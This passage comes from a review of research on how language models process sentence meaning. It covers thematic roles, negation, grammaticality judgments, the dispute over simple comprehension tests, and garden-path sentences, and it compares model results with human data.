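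### Thematic roles inside models

In the swapped sentences, one version describes a more typical event than the other. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, removed this clue by using events in which either participant could plausibly act on the other, such as a lawyer saving an author. Linguists call the participants' parts in an event thematic roles. The agent acts, and the patient is acted on.

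Denning and colleagues measured how similar each model's representation of a sentence was to its representations of altered versions. They tested four pretrained models: BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Persimmon with 8 billion. For "The lawyer saved the author", the important comparison was between these two versions:

- "The author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same meaning but is passive.
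- "The author saved the lawyer", which has the same structure but the opposite roles.

In all four models, the sentence with the opposite roles was closer to the original than the passive sentence was, but people rated the passive sentence as more similar in meaning. The model results were consistent across 94 sets of sentences, although somewhat less so for Llama 2.

Denning and colleagues concluded that syntax influenced the representations more than thematic roles did. But some of the similarity may come from shared vocabulary, because the sentence with reversed roles has exactly the same words as the original, while the passive adds *was* and *by*.

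Their second experiment used 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 structures, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man." They trained classifiers to decide whether two sentences had the same or opposite roles, and tested them on structures left out of training. Classifiers that used the activity of a model's hidden units, which make up its representation of a sentence, were mostly less than 60% accurate. The best result came from one layer of GPT-2, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures they left out.

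BERT's attention heads did much better. The best one reached 79%, and it generally directed more attention from the verb to the agent than to the patient, even when the sentence structure changed. Among people, 70.3% rated the pair with matching roles as more similar, though they were not asked directly who gave what to whom. Denning and colleagues could test only BERT's heads, because their method required attention in both directions and the other three models attend only to earlier words.

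The hidden units may contain more information than their low accuracy suggests. The classifier received the difference between two sentence representations and could only draw a straight boundary. If a model encodes the roles as +1 when the man gives and −1 when the woman does, the difference is 0 when the roles match. When they don't match, it is +2 or −2, depending on which sentence comes first. No single cut-off separates 0 from both +2 and −2, so the classifier would make errors even if the model encoded the roles perfectly in this way.

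If a model gives a wrong answer about who did what, it may lack the information, fail to use it, or misunderstand the question. Behavioral tests cannot distinguish these cases, but experiments like this, which look inside the model, can help. In BERT, some attention heads carried information about the roles even though the sentence representation hardly reflected it. But a classifier's success in detecting this information does not show that the model uses it, and Denning and colleagues did not change the heads to see whether the model's predictions changed. They also excluded models trained on human preferences, so their results do not cover the chatbots that people use.

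### Comparing models with brain activity

*When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025) directly compared models with people's brain activity. Thirty people read 108 sentences while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recorded activity throughout their brains. The sentences came in six groups of 18, each built from a base sentence such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some versions added details or replaced a word. Others swapped the roles, so that, for example, the director brought the cameraman to the equipment.

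For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the brain activity was and how similar a model's representations were, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of similarities. A model scores well if its representations are more similar for sentences that produce more similar brain activity. The 918 pairs within the six groups were the most informative because their sentences share many words.

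| Method of representing sentences | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Five transformers, averaged | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of the relations in the sentence | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate word meanings for each role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The brain results come from the language network, a set of regions that respond to language. The transformers did better than the method that ignores word order, but worse than the two that represent structure explicitly. The transformers tended to rate sentences with swapped roles as too similar. Fodor and colleagues concluded that transformers represent sentence meaning differently from the brain.

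They may still be able to work out who did what. When the researchers asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to rate the similarity of the same pairs, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any method in the table. The role-based method also relied on GPT-4 to label the roles. People's similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the brain data, so a poor match with brain activity is not evidence of poor understanding.

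The journal eLife published *When word order matters* together with the reviewers' comments. In the original reviews, one reviewer objected that the sentences were not fully matched in vocabulary, so the remaining word differences could have affected both the brain and the model similarities. The reviewer recommended using more minimal pairs. The researchers agreed that most of their pairs were not minimal, but said they had wanted more complex and varied sentences.

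Another reviewer of the revised *When word order matters* recommended analyzing the swapped sentences separately, since the words in each pair should be the same. The researchers declined because this would leave far fewer pairs and remove the comparison between types of change. Without that analysis, it is unclear how much of the transformers' disadvantage comes from role reversal in particular. The same reviewer pointed out that the structural methods matched activity best in the visual cortex, which suggests that the sentences' appearance had some influence. When the researchers controlled for visual similarity, the transformers' correlations fell more than those of the role-based method.

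### Negation in newer models

Negation still causes errors in some models from 2026. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight models ordinary questions and negated versions, such as "What is *not* the capital of Spain?", which any city except Madrid would answer. Their dataset has 105,048 examples from six benchmarks on facts, logical reasoning and images, negated with *not*, *n't*, *never* or *by no means*. They counted how often a model that had answered the ordinary question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one.

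| Model | Ordinary questions correct | Same answer repeated under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% |

When the models changed their answer, they almost always gave another of the right type, such as a different city. They were more likely to repeat the original answer when they had been more confident in it, so they made more errors on negated questions about facts they had learned well.

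The three Gemma models improved with size. Size is not the only factor, though, since GPT-5.6 Luna answered more ordinary questions correctly than Gemma 3 27B but repeated itself more often. The strange wording may also contribute. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model that treats the question as a mistake would answer "Madrid".

To find out how models process negation, Yoon and colleagues studied four of the open models, using negated questions that the models had answered correctly. Adding a negation shifted the internal representation in a similar direction across questions. In Gemma 3 12B, subtracting this shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. This is stronger evidence than probing provides, because changing the representation changed the answer.

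The main effects of the change are to weaken the attention heads that retrieve the original answer and to activate units that favor a particular alternative of the same type, such as Paris for cities. This process can fail if the original answer has too much support to suppress, or if the favored alternative is the answer to avoid. For instance, a model that favors Paris would be more likely to answer wrongly when asked what is not the capital of France. Yoon and colleagues used this finding to design a training method that requires a larger shift when the model is more confident in the original answer. The method reduced the errors with less loss of general ability than standard fine-tuning.

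The wording of a negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 yes-or-no questions about words such as *probably* and *might*. One item says that Savir is probably going to be at a party and asks whether it is true that Savir might be there. The negated version asks whether it is false that Savir might be there, so the right answer changes from yes to no.

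They scored each model by the lower of two accuracies, one on questions where the answer is yes and one on questions where it is no. A model that always answers yes gets 100% and 0%, so its score is 0%. Only nine of the 29 models did better than chance by this measure. Most favored one answer regardless of the logic, and this bias did not depend on negation.

In a separate comparison, Hasan and colleagues replaced negative adjectives with *not*, changing "Is it incorrect that...?" to "Is it not correct that...?" Accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between wordings they treat as equivalent. But, as they acknowledge, English speakers often use "Is it not correct that...?" to invite agreement. A model that answers "yes" may be following ordinary usage, so part of the gap may come from an ambiguous question rather than a failure to process negation.

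Most of the models that Yoon and colleagues tested had downloadable weights, and the two commercial models were not their developers' most capable ones. The strongest models of late 2026 may therefore have different error rates.

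## The dispute over simple comprehension questions

Some of the errors on negated questions may have come from the way researchers asked them. A similar concern is central to a dispute that began in 2023, when two groups drew opposite conclusions from largely the same sentences. One, including Vittoria Dentella and Evelina Leivada, argues that models lack a humanlike grasp of language. The other, including Jennifer Hu and Adele Goldberg, argues that the tests made models look worse, and people look better, than they are.

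### Asking models to judge sentences

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 sentences was "grammatically correct in English". The sentences covered eight phenomena, including agreement with an attractor, the order of adverbs and center embedding (one clause placed inside another). Half the sentences for each phenomenon were grammatical. The researchers asked about every sentence ten times, between November 2022 and February 2023.

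The models answered "yes" 74.7% of the time. Since half of the sentences were grammatical, a model's accuracy and its share of "yes" answers are enough to calculate how often it accepted each kind of sentence.

| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" to grammatical sentences | "Yes" to ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 69% | 51% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 95% | 84% |
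| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 82% | 68% |

All three models accepted grammatical sentences more often than ungrammatical ones, but only by 11 to 18 percentage points. The model text-davinci-003 scored very high on the grammatical half mostly because it tends to answer "yes".

The answers were also unstable. On average, nearly two of a model's ten answers about a sentence differed from its most common answer. Random variation does not explain the low accuracy, however, because counting only each model's most common answer to each sentence raised the share of "yes" to 85.0%. Dentella and colleagues put the same question to 80 people, who did about as well as the models on the grammatical sentences and far better on the ungrammatical ones. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned the rules.

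### Comparing probabilities for the same material

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) built a minimal pair from each of the 80 sentences and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences in each pair, as in BLiMP. The models had perfect or near-perfect scores on every phenomenon except center embedding, on which people had also done badly, with 47.1% accuracy.

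People also tended to accept a sentence more often when its surprisal was lower relative to its counterpart's, with correlations of −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003. Some of the variation in people's judgments comes from sentences whose grammaticality is doubtful. For example, 43% of participants accepted order-of-adverbs sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study counted as ungrammatical.

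Hu and colleagues also repeated the questioning with the human instructions, because the original study had instructed models and people differently. People had pressed one key for "correct" and another for "not correct", while the models could answer at any length. With the human instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than people. The two davinci models stayed near chance, although text-davinci-003 no longer favored "yes". The same model could therefore fail when asked about a sentence but succeed when researchers compared its probabilities.

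### Why answers and probabilities can disagree

A researcher can test whether a model has learned subject-verb agreement by giving it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities of *is* and *are*. The researcher can also quote the same words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, point out that the two methods are not guaranteed to give the same result. To answer the question, the model has to understand it, apply what it has learned to the quoted words and report the outcome.

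They compared the two methods in six models, using three styles of question. Measuring probabilities directly nearly always gave the best accuracy. The models' answers matched the probabilities less closely as the task moved further from ordinary word prediction. Asking a model to choose between two sentences worked better than asking about each one separately, at least for models that could do the task at all.

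Dentella and colleagues anticipated the objection that the models they tested might not understand the question. They replied that if critics can reject any test that models fail, nobody can refute the claim that models have humanlike abilities. This is a fair worry, but models can also fail tests that compare probabilities instead of asking questions, as Marvin and Linzen's LSTM did on agreement across relative clauses.

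Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found that 21 open models had high accuracy both when their probabilities were measured and when they were asked about grammar directly, so measuring probabilities is not always more favorable to models. But a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than would be expected of answers from another model with nearly the same knowledge. Models can therefore answer questions about grammar well without using the probabilities that researchers would measure.

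*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, October 2026) reported a case in which asking worked better than comparing probabilities for some models. Pasternak tested 17 models on emphasis, using 282 pairs of sentences. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", for example, the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural, and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. The emphasis was marked with capitals, italics and other common devices. Every model gave the natural sentence the higher probability more often than chance, and for the smaller models, comparing probabilities worked better than asking. But several of the larger Gemma 4 models did much better when asked to choose between the two sentences.

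Pasternak argues that models seldom write emphasized words without a reason in the preceding text, so both sentences are improbable and comparing their probabilities becomes noisy. Asking the model to choose between two sentences already in the prompt avoids this problem. To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual markers with random symbols, which models are even less likely to write. Accuracy fell proportionally more when comparing probabilities than when asking the model to choose, as the explanation predicts.

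The bias towards "yes" is not a general feature of models either, and its direction evidently depends on the model and the task. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five later models, including GPT-4o, questions about legal texts in several wordings. When Braun reworded English questions with two named options as yes-or-no questions, all five models chose the second option, now worded as "no", 31% to 203% more often.

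### Whether probability can sort single sentences

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected in *Reply to Hu et al* that comparing probabilities had made the task easier. People had judged one sentence at a time, without a matched counterpart. The researchers argued that if probability reflects grammaticality, some level of surprisal should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they could find classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, about as poor as the models' original answers.

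Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answered that a cut-off should fail even for a model that has learned the grammar. In their account, the probability of a sentence *s* depends on what someone wants to express, the message *m*, and on whether they express it grammatically (*g* = 1) or with an error (*g* = 0):

*P*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *m*, *g*) × *P*(*g* | *m*) × *P*(*m*), summed over all *m* and *g*

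Suppose that a particular error makes a sentence 100 times less likely, that one message has a probability of one in a million, and that another has a probability of one in a billion. Ignoring the small chance of other errors, the four sentences have roughly these probabilities:

| Message | Grammatical sentence | Sentence with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
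| Rare | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

In both pairs, the grammatical sentence is 100 times as likely as the ungrammatical one. But the ungrammatical sentence with the common message is ten times as likely as the grammatical sentence with the rare one, so no probability cut-off can separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The same effect occurs with real sentences in GPT-2, which gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon.

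Hu and colleagues tested the account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As they predicted, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, differences within pairs tracked differences in people's judgments, and probability separated unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences poorly. The failure of a probability cut-off is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks grammatical knowledge, but it does show that the probability of an isolated sentence cannot replace the kind of judgment people gave.

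There is other evidence that models can distinguish individual grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that probing classifiers predicted grammaticality better than probability did. The classifiers' scores correlated only moderately with the probabilities, so they were not just measuring probability. As with other probing results, though, it is unclear whether the models use what the classifiers detect.

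GPT-4's higher accuracy under the human instructions is more direct evidence, because GPT-4 judged the sentences one at a time. Leivada and colleagues criticized the scoring of those answers. In one case, a model had to answer "C" for a correct sentence or "N" for an incorrect one, and wrote "I will be meeting with John and Karen C". The other group counted this as a correct "C". That was too generous, but Leivada and colleagues give no evidence that such cases were common enough to put GPT-4 below people. Their follow-up, *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (2025), also found that ChatGPT-4 judged sentences significantly better than ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard.

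### Forty questions about who did what

Critics had said that judging grammaticality is a special skill, so the next study used ordinary questions about the content of short texts. For *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) wrote 40 items with common verbs, proper names, and no pronouns or negation. Each item named three or five people, and the right answer was "yes" for half of the items.

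One item begins "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly." The question is whether, in this context, Molly was kissed. Molly kisses Donna but is only hugged herself, so the target answer is "no". A model that noticed only that *Molly* and *kissed* occur close together would say "yes".

The target answer also depends on the assumption that the text mentions every kiss, since someone else could have kissed Molly. Dentella and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may take a kiss to be mutual and answer "yes".

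They gave the items to seven models, mostly in December 2023. Each model answered every question three times with no limit on length and three times with an instruction to use one word, for a total of 1,680 answers. The 400 human participants each answered half of the questions three times, giving 24,000 more. (The abstract puts the total at 26,680, but these figures add up to 25,680.)

Taken together, the models did not differ significantly from chance, but their scores varied widely. Bard was below chance, Falcon and Llama 2 reached 66%, and GPT-4 reached 83%. The researchers also noted that 51 people made no errors, while GPT-4 made some. This is a very demanding comparison, because the other 349 people made errors too. The researchers concluded that the models lacked a real understanding of language and suggested that the cause might be a missing mechanism for combining grammar and meaning.

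### Whether people should be able to reread

In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) disputed that these items are simple. They pointed out that the items contain many names and irrelevant details, and that the sparse punctuation invites misreadings. They argued that rereading such a text to find the answer is closer to solving a puzzle than to normal comprehension. They gave the same items to 120 new participants. Half saw the text and question together, and the other half saw the question only after the text had disappeared.

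The journal version, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026), adds GPT-5, tested in December 2025. The next table combines the results for one-word answers from both versions.

| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| o1-mini and GPT-5 | 100% |
| People in the original study | 90% |
| New participants, able to reread | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
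| Falcon | 76% |
| New participants, unable to reread | 73.0% |

The preprint's abstract credits the perfect score to o1, an OpenAI model that reasons step by step before it answers, but the introduction names the smaller o1-mini. The journal version names only o1-mini.

Whether the older models beat people depends on which group of participants is the right comparison. Rakshit and colleagues prefer to compare the models with participants who could not reread, because listeners usually hear a sentence once and some models' word predictions correlate with reading times in experiments that prevent looking back. They acknowledge that a model has access to the whole text when it answers.

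The people who could reread the text are the closer match for the models, because models can draw on every word of it when answering, which a person relying on memory can't do. The parallel is not exact. Models of this kind process each word using only the words before it, so they process the text before they reach the question and can't go through it again with the question in mind. The 73.0% figure is still useful because it shows how much people's own accuracy depends on being able to look back, and so how misleading it is to call the items effortless.

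In the closer comparison, GPT-4 and Falcon did somewhat worse than the average person, though GPT-4's deficit of about four points is small given that it gave only 120 one-word answers. The original finding therefore holds in a weaker form for the 2023 models, but not for o1-mini and GPT-5, which did better than people even when the people could reread. Their perfect scores also count against the suggestion that language models lack something the task requires, unless reasoning models have acquired it.

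It is unclear why the new participants who could reread scored about five points lower than the original ones. Rakshit and colleagues say the original average was higher because it included two very easy attention checks, such as asking whether a red door is red. However, Dentella and colleagues say they excluded these checks from their analyses. Including them would also make little difference. If 5% of the questions were checks that everyone passed, an overall average of 90% would mean about 89.5% on the rest.

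### Reciprocal verbs

The reply also examined the assumption about kissing. In 40% of the items, the question is about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people often do to each other. The new participants made more errors on these items in both conditions, as had the original participants. Bard and Gemini, the weakest models, also made more errors on them. Rakshit and colleagues take this to suggest that models and people draw some of the same everyday inferences, which the scoring counts as mistakes.

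This inference explains only some of the errors. A model that got all 16 of these items wrong and every other item right would still score 60%, so the inference can't explain a below-chance score like Bard's. It also matters only when the correct answer is "no", since a mutual kiss would not change a correct "yes".

For Llama 2, the researchers compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after each item. The target answer was more probable for all 40 items, though by a smaller margin when the verb was reciprocal. This result is surprisingly far above the 66% in the original study, because a model's one-word answer comes from the same kind of probabilities. Part of the difference must come from the long answers included in the 66%. The rest may come from the wording of the prompt, random choices among likely words, or the repeated questions, which Rakshit and colleagues think could have led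 models to change their answers. It is hard to say which result better describes Llama 2 without a comparison that changes one of these factors at a time.

### How the researchers scored long answers

The two groups also disagree about how to score the 840 answers that models gave without a length limit. In the preprint, two coders judged that the original study had scored 25% of these too harshly or incorrectly. In one item, Molly laughed at Andrew, and the question is whether anyone laughed at Andrew. Falcon's answer, that Molly did, is correct, but the original coders marked it wrong.

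Other cases are less clear. In one item, Mary hugged Molly, and the question was whether Molly hugged John. The model Mixtral answered that the text did not contain enough information. The original coders marked this wrong because the target answer was "no", yet their rules gave credit to long answers that contained no clear error, even if those answers did not state the target.

For the journal version, the researchers recruited 350 people to judge the answers and overruled the original score only when at least 80% of an answer's judges disagreed with it. By this standard, 191 answers marked wrong were right and 54 marked right were wrong. The corrections would raise the models' accuracy on long answers by about 16 percentage points. But the judges failed to reach 80% agreement in either direction on about 38% of the answers, and people in the same study had made many errors on the questions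 themselves. Checking each answer against the events in the text, as in the Falcon example, would be more reliable.

The scoring of long answers weakens the original study's claim that models did worse when they could explain their answers. It does not affect the table's comparison of people and models, which uses one-word answers.

A similar problem arises with seven sentences that Dentella and colleagues used to introduce their study. GPT-3 and ChatGPT-3.5 had mostly misjudged whether these sentences were grammatical, but the new participants also disagreed with the target judgments. On a scale from 1 (ungrammatical) to 7 (grammatical), they gave an average of 2.08 to "Dogs dogs dog dogs", which follows the rules of English, and 4.71 to "The key to the drawers are on the table", which breaks them. Rakshit and colleagues count six conflicts with the targets, using 3.5 as the dividing line,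 but the midpoint of the scale is 4, which leaves five.

GPT-4o's judgments of similar new sentences depended on whether the prompt specified an expert's standard. With a neutral prompt, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.60. When prompted to answer as an expert in generative syntax, which defines grammaticality by formal rules, it matched the target judgments on five of the seven sentences. That is too few sentences for a precise estimate, but the results show that a model can get a low score for agreeing with ordinary speakers.

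Dentella and colleagues do not appear to have published a response to the reply on comprehension. There are no published results on the 40 questions for models from late 2026. GPT-5 already scored 100%, so the questions can no longer measure improvement.

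## Garden-path sentences, comprehension errors and reading times

GPT-5 answered all 40 of those questions correctly, but in another study it missed more than half of the questions about garden-path sentences when it was set to reason only briefly. These sentences first lead the reader to a wrong interpretation. A separate problem is that the probabilities models give to words greatly underpredict how much people slow down when they read such sentences.

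### How the wrong reading arises and lingers

In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods," the verb *hunted* can take an object or stand without one. *The deer* looks like its object because people hunt deer. But *ran* needs a subject, and *the deer* is the only candidate, so the reader has to detach it from *hunted* and make it the subject of a new clause. *Hunted* then has no object, and the sentence leaves unspecified what the man hunted. A comma after *hunted* would have prevented the misreading.

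Readers often complete only part of this revision and keep some of their first reading. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) describes a 2001 study in which Christianson and colleagues asked people questions about such sentences. People understood that the deer ran, but many still thought that the man had hunted it. In a later experiment by Patson and colleagues, people who paraphrased "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" often wrote that the boy washed the dog and the dog barked.

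Amouyal and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the error. Readers may fail to revise the structure, they may assume whatever is plausible, or they may look for an object because a verb like *hunt* implies one. To separate these, the researchers reordered the clauses ("The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted"), which removes the garden path. They also replaced the deer with a child, which a man is unlikely to hunt, and used verbs such as *wash*, which without an object means washing oneself.

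Each participant saw one sentence, a word at a time, and answered one question about it within five seconds. People answered 95.4% of simple questions correctly, such as "Did the deer run into the woods?" On questions about the misreading, such as "Did the man hunt the deer?", they averaged 37.0%. The table shows how often people gave the target answer, "no," to these questions, and the results for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model.

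| Sentence | People, garden path | People, reordered | Gemma 2 9B, garden path | Gemma 2 9B, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods | 13.3% | 19.8% | 14.9% | 22.4% |
| While the man hunted the child ran into the woods | 48.0% | 56.0% | 36.4% | 55.0% |
| While the boy washed the dog barked loudly | 30.4% | 63.7% | 20.3% | 46.2% |

In people, the garden path made a difference of about 33 percentage points for verbs like *wash*, but only 6.5 points for verbs like *hunt* with a plausible object, which was not statistically significant. About 80% of people failed to answer "no" to the *hunt* items even when the word order gave them no reason to misread the sentence. Most of their errors on these items therefore came from something other than a failure to revise the structure.

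### Whether "no" is the right answer

In one test item used by Amouyal and colleagues, a man is hunting and a deer runs into the woods. A reader could reasonably conclude that he was hunting the deer. Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate answer for verbs like *hunt* is "not necessarily," but they followed earlier experiments in counting "yes" as wrong. In another item, a secretary types while a memo nears completion. Few readers would doubt that the secretary was typing the memo, but the target answer is again "no."

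For verbs like *wash*, the answer key is much more reliable, because "the boy washed" has a complete meaning without the dog. Models also had trouble with those sentences, so possible mistakes in the answer key do not explain all their errors.

A paraphrasing task gives further evidence that models misread the structure. The researchers had models split each sentence in two. For the first example, the correct answer is "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Nearly all the models scored above 90% on the reordered sentences, but every model did worse on the garden paths. A general tendency to infer that the man hunted the deer cannot explain this difference, because it would affect both word orders.

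OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 showed a similar pattern. For verbs like *wash*, 75.0% of its pictures of garden-path sentences depicted the misreading, such as a boy washing a dog, compared with 20.8% for the reordered sentences. For verbs like *hunt* with plausible objects, the shares were 80.0% and 75.6%, so word order made little difference, as with people's answers.

### Seven difficult structures

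In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), the same researchers compared garden paths with other sentences that people find hard. They tested 31 models and used 5,380 human answers, 900 of them from the earlier study. The procedure for people was the same, with one item per person and each word on screen for 0.4 seconds.

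Four of the seven structures are garden paths. The other three are difficult for different reasons:

- **Depth-charge sentences** combine several negative elements. "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" sounds like a warning to take every injury seriously. But an injury "too trivial to be ignored" would be one so trivial that nobody could ignore it. The sentence denies that any such injury exists, so its literal meaning is that people can ignore them all.
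- **Double center embedding** places one clause inside another, which is itself inside a third, so the reader has to keep several unfinished clauses in mind.
- **Interference sentences** contain two similar nouns, such as *banker* and *barber*, which readers may confuse when they recall who did what.

Every test sentence has a baseline, a version without the difficulty. The baseline for "The chef hired last month worked overtime" is "The chef which was hired last month worked overtime," where the added words make clear that someone hired the chef. The question is the same for both. If a model fails on the test sentence but not on the baseline, the difficult structure is the likely cause. If it fails on both, the cause is probably something else, perhaps the question or the target answer.

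The next table gives accuracy for people and for GPT-5 at low and high reasoning effort. The researchers report the high-effort results as changes from the low-effort ones, so the last column adds each change to the low-effort accuracy.

| Test sentence, question and target answer | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, low effort, baseline | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. Did the man hunt the deer? (No) | 13.3% | 32% | 27% | 87% |
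| The complex houses married soldiers. Are there complex houses? (No) | 18.5% | 45% | 80% | 81% |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. Did the policeman see the lights? (No) | 29.7% | 45% | 53% | 92% |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. Did the chef hire someone? (No) | 41.7% | 65% | 98% | 94% |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. Can you ignore head injuries? (Yes) | 28.0% | 83% | 94% | 82% |
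| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. Who did the student like? (The teacher) | 32.3% | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. Did the barber climb the mountain? (No) | 36.9% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

With low effort, GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on the four garden-path structures and 93.7% on the other three. Amouyal and colleagues (2026) give the same two figures in the version published at ACL. The preprint's averages over all seven structures are 28.3% for people and 88.9% for GPT-5 with high effort. The plain averages of the columns above are slightly higher, at 28.6% and 90.4%.

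GPT-5's score of 46.8% exaggerates how often garden paths misled it. It averaged only 64.5% on the four baselines, so the difficult structure accounts for about 18 points of its 53-point shortfall. On the deer sentences, it did no better without the garden path than with it. It also often answered "yes" when asked whether a policeman who saw *that* the lights were off saw the lights, which is a natural answer.

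GPT-5 scored 33 points lower on sentences like the one about the chef than on the baseline, which is the clearest evidence of misreading. The gap for "The complex houses married soldiers" is about as large but harder to interpret, because the baseline changes *houses* to *housed* and so no longer contains the question's phrase *complex houses*. Part of the gap may therefore come from matching words between the question and the sentence.

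More reasoning helped GPT-5 in two ways. On the chef sentences, it raised the score to 94%, close to the low-effort baseline of 98%, as we would expect if the model had stopped misreading them. On the deer sentences, it raised the score by 55 points, even though removing the garden path had not helped at all. Most of that gain must have come from keeping more strictly to what the sentence states, rather than from parsing it better.

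Reasoning lowered the average score of Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba, by 25.7 points. But OpenAI's o3 gained 8.3 points, and its score on the deer sentences rose from 49% to 70%. The study did not include Anthropic's models or Google's commercial ones, and its newest model is from 2025.

### Why the weakest and strongest models show no gap

Amouyal and colleagues also checked whether each model did better on the simpler baselines than on the test sentences, as people do. Many did, but the gap tended to disappear in the weakest and strongest models, because very weak models have trouble with both versions and very strong models get nearly everything right on both.

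Of four Meta Llama models, only the two middle sizes scored lower on the interference test sentences than on the baselines. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 34% on the test sentences and 44% on the baselines, and the 11-billion model scored 82% and 90%. The 1-billion model scored 35% and 32%, and the 90-billion model scored 93% and 91%.

The model size at which the gap between test sentences and baselines disappears depends on the structure. GPT-4o had no gap on double center embedding, where it scored 90% on the test sentences and 88% on the baselines, but on depth-charge sentences it scored 32% and 78%. A missing gap is ambiguous unless we also look at the scores. GPT-5 with low effort had no gap on the deer sentences either, but it scored only about 30% on both versions, so a ceiling effect does not explain this result well. The answer key is a more likely reason.

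Similarly, a higher score doesn't always mean better comprehension. For most models, the accuracy figure is the average probability of the target answer, so a model that gives every answer about the same probability scores near the middle. The smallest Gemma 3 model scored 40% on the deer sentences and 39% on their baselines, far above people's 13.3%. It probably didn't strongly favor either answer for either version, while most people were confident that the man hunted the deer.

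### Whether the comparison with people is fair

The models beat people on average, but participants had only five seconds to answer and could not look back at the sentence, a restriction that lowered their scores on the 40 questions. The models had the whole sentence available, plus four solved examples with easier structures. The human scores therefore reflect reading under these restrictions, not how well people understand these sentences in ordinary reading.

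The restrictions alone, however, do not explain the low scores. In the earlier study, the same procedure produced 95.4% accuracy on the simple questions. But the target answer to those questions was "yes," while the target answer to the questions about misreadings was "no." Anyone who tends to say "yes" when unsure would score higher on the simple questions and lower on the others. Comparing each test sentence with its baseline largely removes this problem, because both have the same question and target answer.

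Testing each person on a single item also prevents people from learning to expect trick sentences. Earlier experiments gave each person many items and found higher accuracy. For verbs like *wash* in the reordered sentences, accuracy was 86%, compared with 63.7% in the single-item study. Amouyal and colleagues suspect that the earlier participants had adapted to the task.

The design is better suited to comparing which structures are hard than to comparing overall scores. Among the open models, larger ones generally ranked the seven structures more as people did, and OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest rank correlation with people, at 0.93. With only seven structures, a small change in one or two scores could change such a correlation considerably. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) propose restricting the models,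 instead of giving people more time, by adding a second task that competes for a model's resources.

### Traces of the abandoned reading inside models

Amouyal and colleagues suggest that garden-path sentences are harder for strong models than the other structures because they require a reader to discard an interpretation. The other structures mainly require working memory, which models have plenty of. They did not test this idea, but a later experiment shows that models keep traces of a discarded interpretation.

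People tend to repeat structures they have just read. A 2006 study by van Gompel and colleagues used this tendency by having people complete fragments such as "While the nurse washed" after reading a sentence. They added an object 33.6% of the time after a garden-path sentence and 29.1% of the time after the same sentence with a comma. The object reading of the garden-path sentence influenced what they wrote next, even though the sentence had ruled that reading out.

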